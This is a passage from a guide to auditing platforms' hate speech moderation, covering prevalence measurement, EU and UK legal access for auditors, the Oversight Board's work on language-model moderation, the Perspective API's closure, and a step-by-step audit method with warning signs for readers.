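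Meta's prevalence figure excludes private messages and covers only the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, according to Meta. Quarterly averages can hide short failures. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

The greater concern for future reports is that similar models may both remove posts and label the prevalence sample. The measurement would then be circular. If the models miss the same posts in both tasks, prevalence will look lower than it is. Between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views. Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, and it had also announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in its next reports. Human labels for part of the sample would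 show whether the models are missing the same posts.

Pinterest separates the two tasks further by using its enforcement scores only for sampling, never as labels. Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so report counts can't replace prevalence estimates.

### What the law gives auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can demand data and explanations, and then gives an opinion on whether the platform has met its duties under the Act and its commitments under codes of conduct.

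Checking a platform's reported figures does not show how much hate speech it misses. Under the hate speech code, TikTok reported reviewing 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours. An auditor could confirm that TikTok calculated this figure correctly without learning anything about hate speech that nobody flagged.

Article 40 is more useful for independent research. It lets researchers apply to a national regulator for non-public data to study risks such as the spread of illegal content, and the measures platforms take against them. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. A company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if disclosure would endanger security or trade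 secrets. Article 40 also covers access to public data, for which researchers don't need this approval.

An auditor of hate speech moderation should ask the platform for the posts it removed, when and why it removed each one, whether a person or a program made the decision, and how many views each post had. With this data, the Twitter audit could have separated the company's deletions from the users' own and included the first ten minutes.

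The Act also created a public database of moderation decisions. In one entry, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), TikTok says it removed content for harassment after someone reported it. The entry includes the rule but not the post, so a reader can't tell whether the decision was right. Because platforms file entries only for content they acted on, the database can't show what they missed.

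In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, while its inquiry into X's handling of illegal content continued. A legal duty to remove posts doesn't guarantee that a platform complies. In the Twitter audit, hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages, although Germany's Network Enforcement Act required platforms to remove illegal content. But that law applied only to illegal content that someone had reported, so it didn't cover every hateful tweet in the sample.

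Britain's Online Safety Act relies more on the regulator, Ofcom, which can demand information from companies and appoint an expert to examine them. The Act didn't give researchers a right to data, but a separate 2025 law allows the government to create one by regulation.

Researchers can also use tools that companies provide. In its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta says that it expanded access to the Meta Content Library, its research database of posts. Before using such a tool for an audit, researchers need to know whether it keeps posts after the platform removes them. If it doesn't, the only hateful posts in a sample drawn a week later will be those the platform left up, and the platform will seem to remove almost nothing.

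### The Oversight Board's work on language models

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has begun to examine moderation by language models. When Meta announced its move to more advanced AI systems in March 2026, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the possible benefits in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, but called for regular audits of how the models perform in practice. They also urged Meta to publish its test results, including those for different cultures and conflict zones.

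In October the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research meant to produce guidance for the whole industry. The Board's first evaluation of language models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), was published in July and examines how willing chatbots are to write criticism of governments, not how accurately they label posts.

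The Board may apply the standard in an earlier paper, the Oversight Board's *Reasonable, proportionate and effective* (2025), which uses a test from human rights law. Under this test, a restriction on speech must have a clear legal basis, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. An auditor therefore needs to record what the platform did as well as whether it acted, because showing a post to fewer people may be proportionate where deleting it would not be.

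In a comment to the Board, CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, recommends looking beyond the text of posts to comments, usernames and audio, and checking whether platforms apply their rules to accounts with large followings. An audit that examines only written words would probably miss one of its examples, an AI-generated video that celebrates the Holocaust and refers to Jews with a juice box emoji because "juice" sounds like "Jews".

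### When a model or platform changes during the audit

The Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration. Many researchers have used Perspective to measure toxic language, and after that date nobody will be able to repeat their work with the same tool. This includes the part of the Twitter simulation that used Perspective scores.

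Anyone with a running study should use the remaining weeks to score a fixed set of posts with both Perspective and its replacement. If Perspective flagged 3.0% of December's posts, and the replacement flagged 2.0% of the same posts and 2.1% of January's, joining the two series would show a fall from 3.0% to 2.1%, even though the rate measured by the replacement alone rose slightly. A single month of overlap isn't enough, because the gap between the models may depend on what people are discussing. It's safer to rescore posts from several earlier months and have people label some from each.

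The same problem arises when a provider replaces a language model, which is another reason to keep the human-labelled posts. An open model that the auditor can store and run is easier to preserve than a commercial service, though it may be less accurate.

The platform's moderation can also change during an audit. Meta was replacing human reviewers with language models throughout 2026, so an audit that pooled posts from February and September would average the results of two different systems. Several short sampling periods are better than one long one, because the auditor can compare results before and after a change. The auditor should also save the platform's rules on each sampling date. If the rules change, people can label all the posts under both versions, which separates the effect of the new rules from changes in what users write or how the platform enforces its rules.

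### The audit, step by step

1. **Choose the question and the rule.** Write down which of the four questions the audit will answer and what result would count as a failure. Save a dated copy of the platform's policy and turn it into a codebook.
2. **Define what the audit covers.** Decide on the languages, the period and the parts of the platform, including comments and usernames if the rule applies to them. Count posts to study enforcement and views to study exposure.
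3. **Arrange access.** Collect posts as soon as possible after publication and record the delay. Apply for removed posts and view counts where the law allows it.
4. **Draw the sample.** Give every post a known chance of selection. Take more posts that have high hate scores or many views, but keep a random sample of the rest. Calculate beforehand how many hateful posts each comparison needs.
5. **Have people label the posts.** Use at least three labellers per post, and don't show them the platform's decision or any model's label. Ask an expert to check some posts that nobody called hateful as well as the disputed ones.
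6. **Test any model the audit uses.** Choose a different model from the platform's, try several task designs, and run identity-swap tests before comparing groups. Use the human labels to correct the model's counts.
7. **Follow every post.** Check after a day, a week, a month and several months whether it is still online. Where possible, record whether the platform or the user removed it, and do the same for a comparison group of non-hateful posts.
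8. **Analyse the results.** Compare removal rates for hateful posts and similar harmless ones, then break them down by severity, reach, target group and language, with margins of error.
9. **Ask the platform to respond.** Send it a sample of the posts on which it and the auditor disagree. Have people who know neither side's decision review them again, and report how many labels changed.

A trial of a few hundred posts is worth running after the third step. It can show that the data tool omits deleted posts, or that labellers read the policy differently, before the auditors spend most of the money.

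### Publishing an audit and reading one

The published audit should include the policy text, the codebook, the sampling probabilities, each labeller's labels and the dates of every check. If the audit used a model, it should also give the version, prompts and error rates. Publishing the posts is harder. The Twitter audit's researchers released the tweets' identification numbers, labels, scores and outcomes, but Twitter's terms didn't allow them to release the text. Anyone checking the labels has to retrieve the tweets from X, which no longer has the ones that disappeared. The full day's collection is in a research archive in Germany. Other auditors should arrange such an archive before they start, so that people with permission can examine the removed posts too.

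The following signs should make a reader cautious:

| Sign | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| The audit counts hateful posts but doesn't say how many posts it examined | More posts, not more hate speech, may explain a rise |
| The sample comes from a keyword search, but the headline is about the whole platform | The search missed other hate speech, and its results aren't typical |
| People checked only the posts that a model flagged | Nobody knows how many hateful posts the model missed |
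| The audit treats one model's labels as the truth | The result may only measure agreement between two models |
| The removal rate has no comparison group | Harmless posts may disappear almost as often |
| Every missing post counts as a removal by the platform | Users may have deleted many of them |
| The labels follow a broader definition than the platform's rule | Some of the supposed failures may be posts that the rule allows |
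| The audit ranks groups or languages without margins of error | A few posts may decide the order |
| A figure changes when the model or the rule does | The posts themselves may not have changed |

Readers should scrutinise a platform's reply to an audit as closely as the audit itself. If the company answers a count of hateful comments with its own prevalence figure, they should check whether both figures cover the same content and period and use the same rules, and who labelled the sample.
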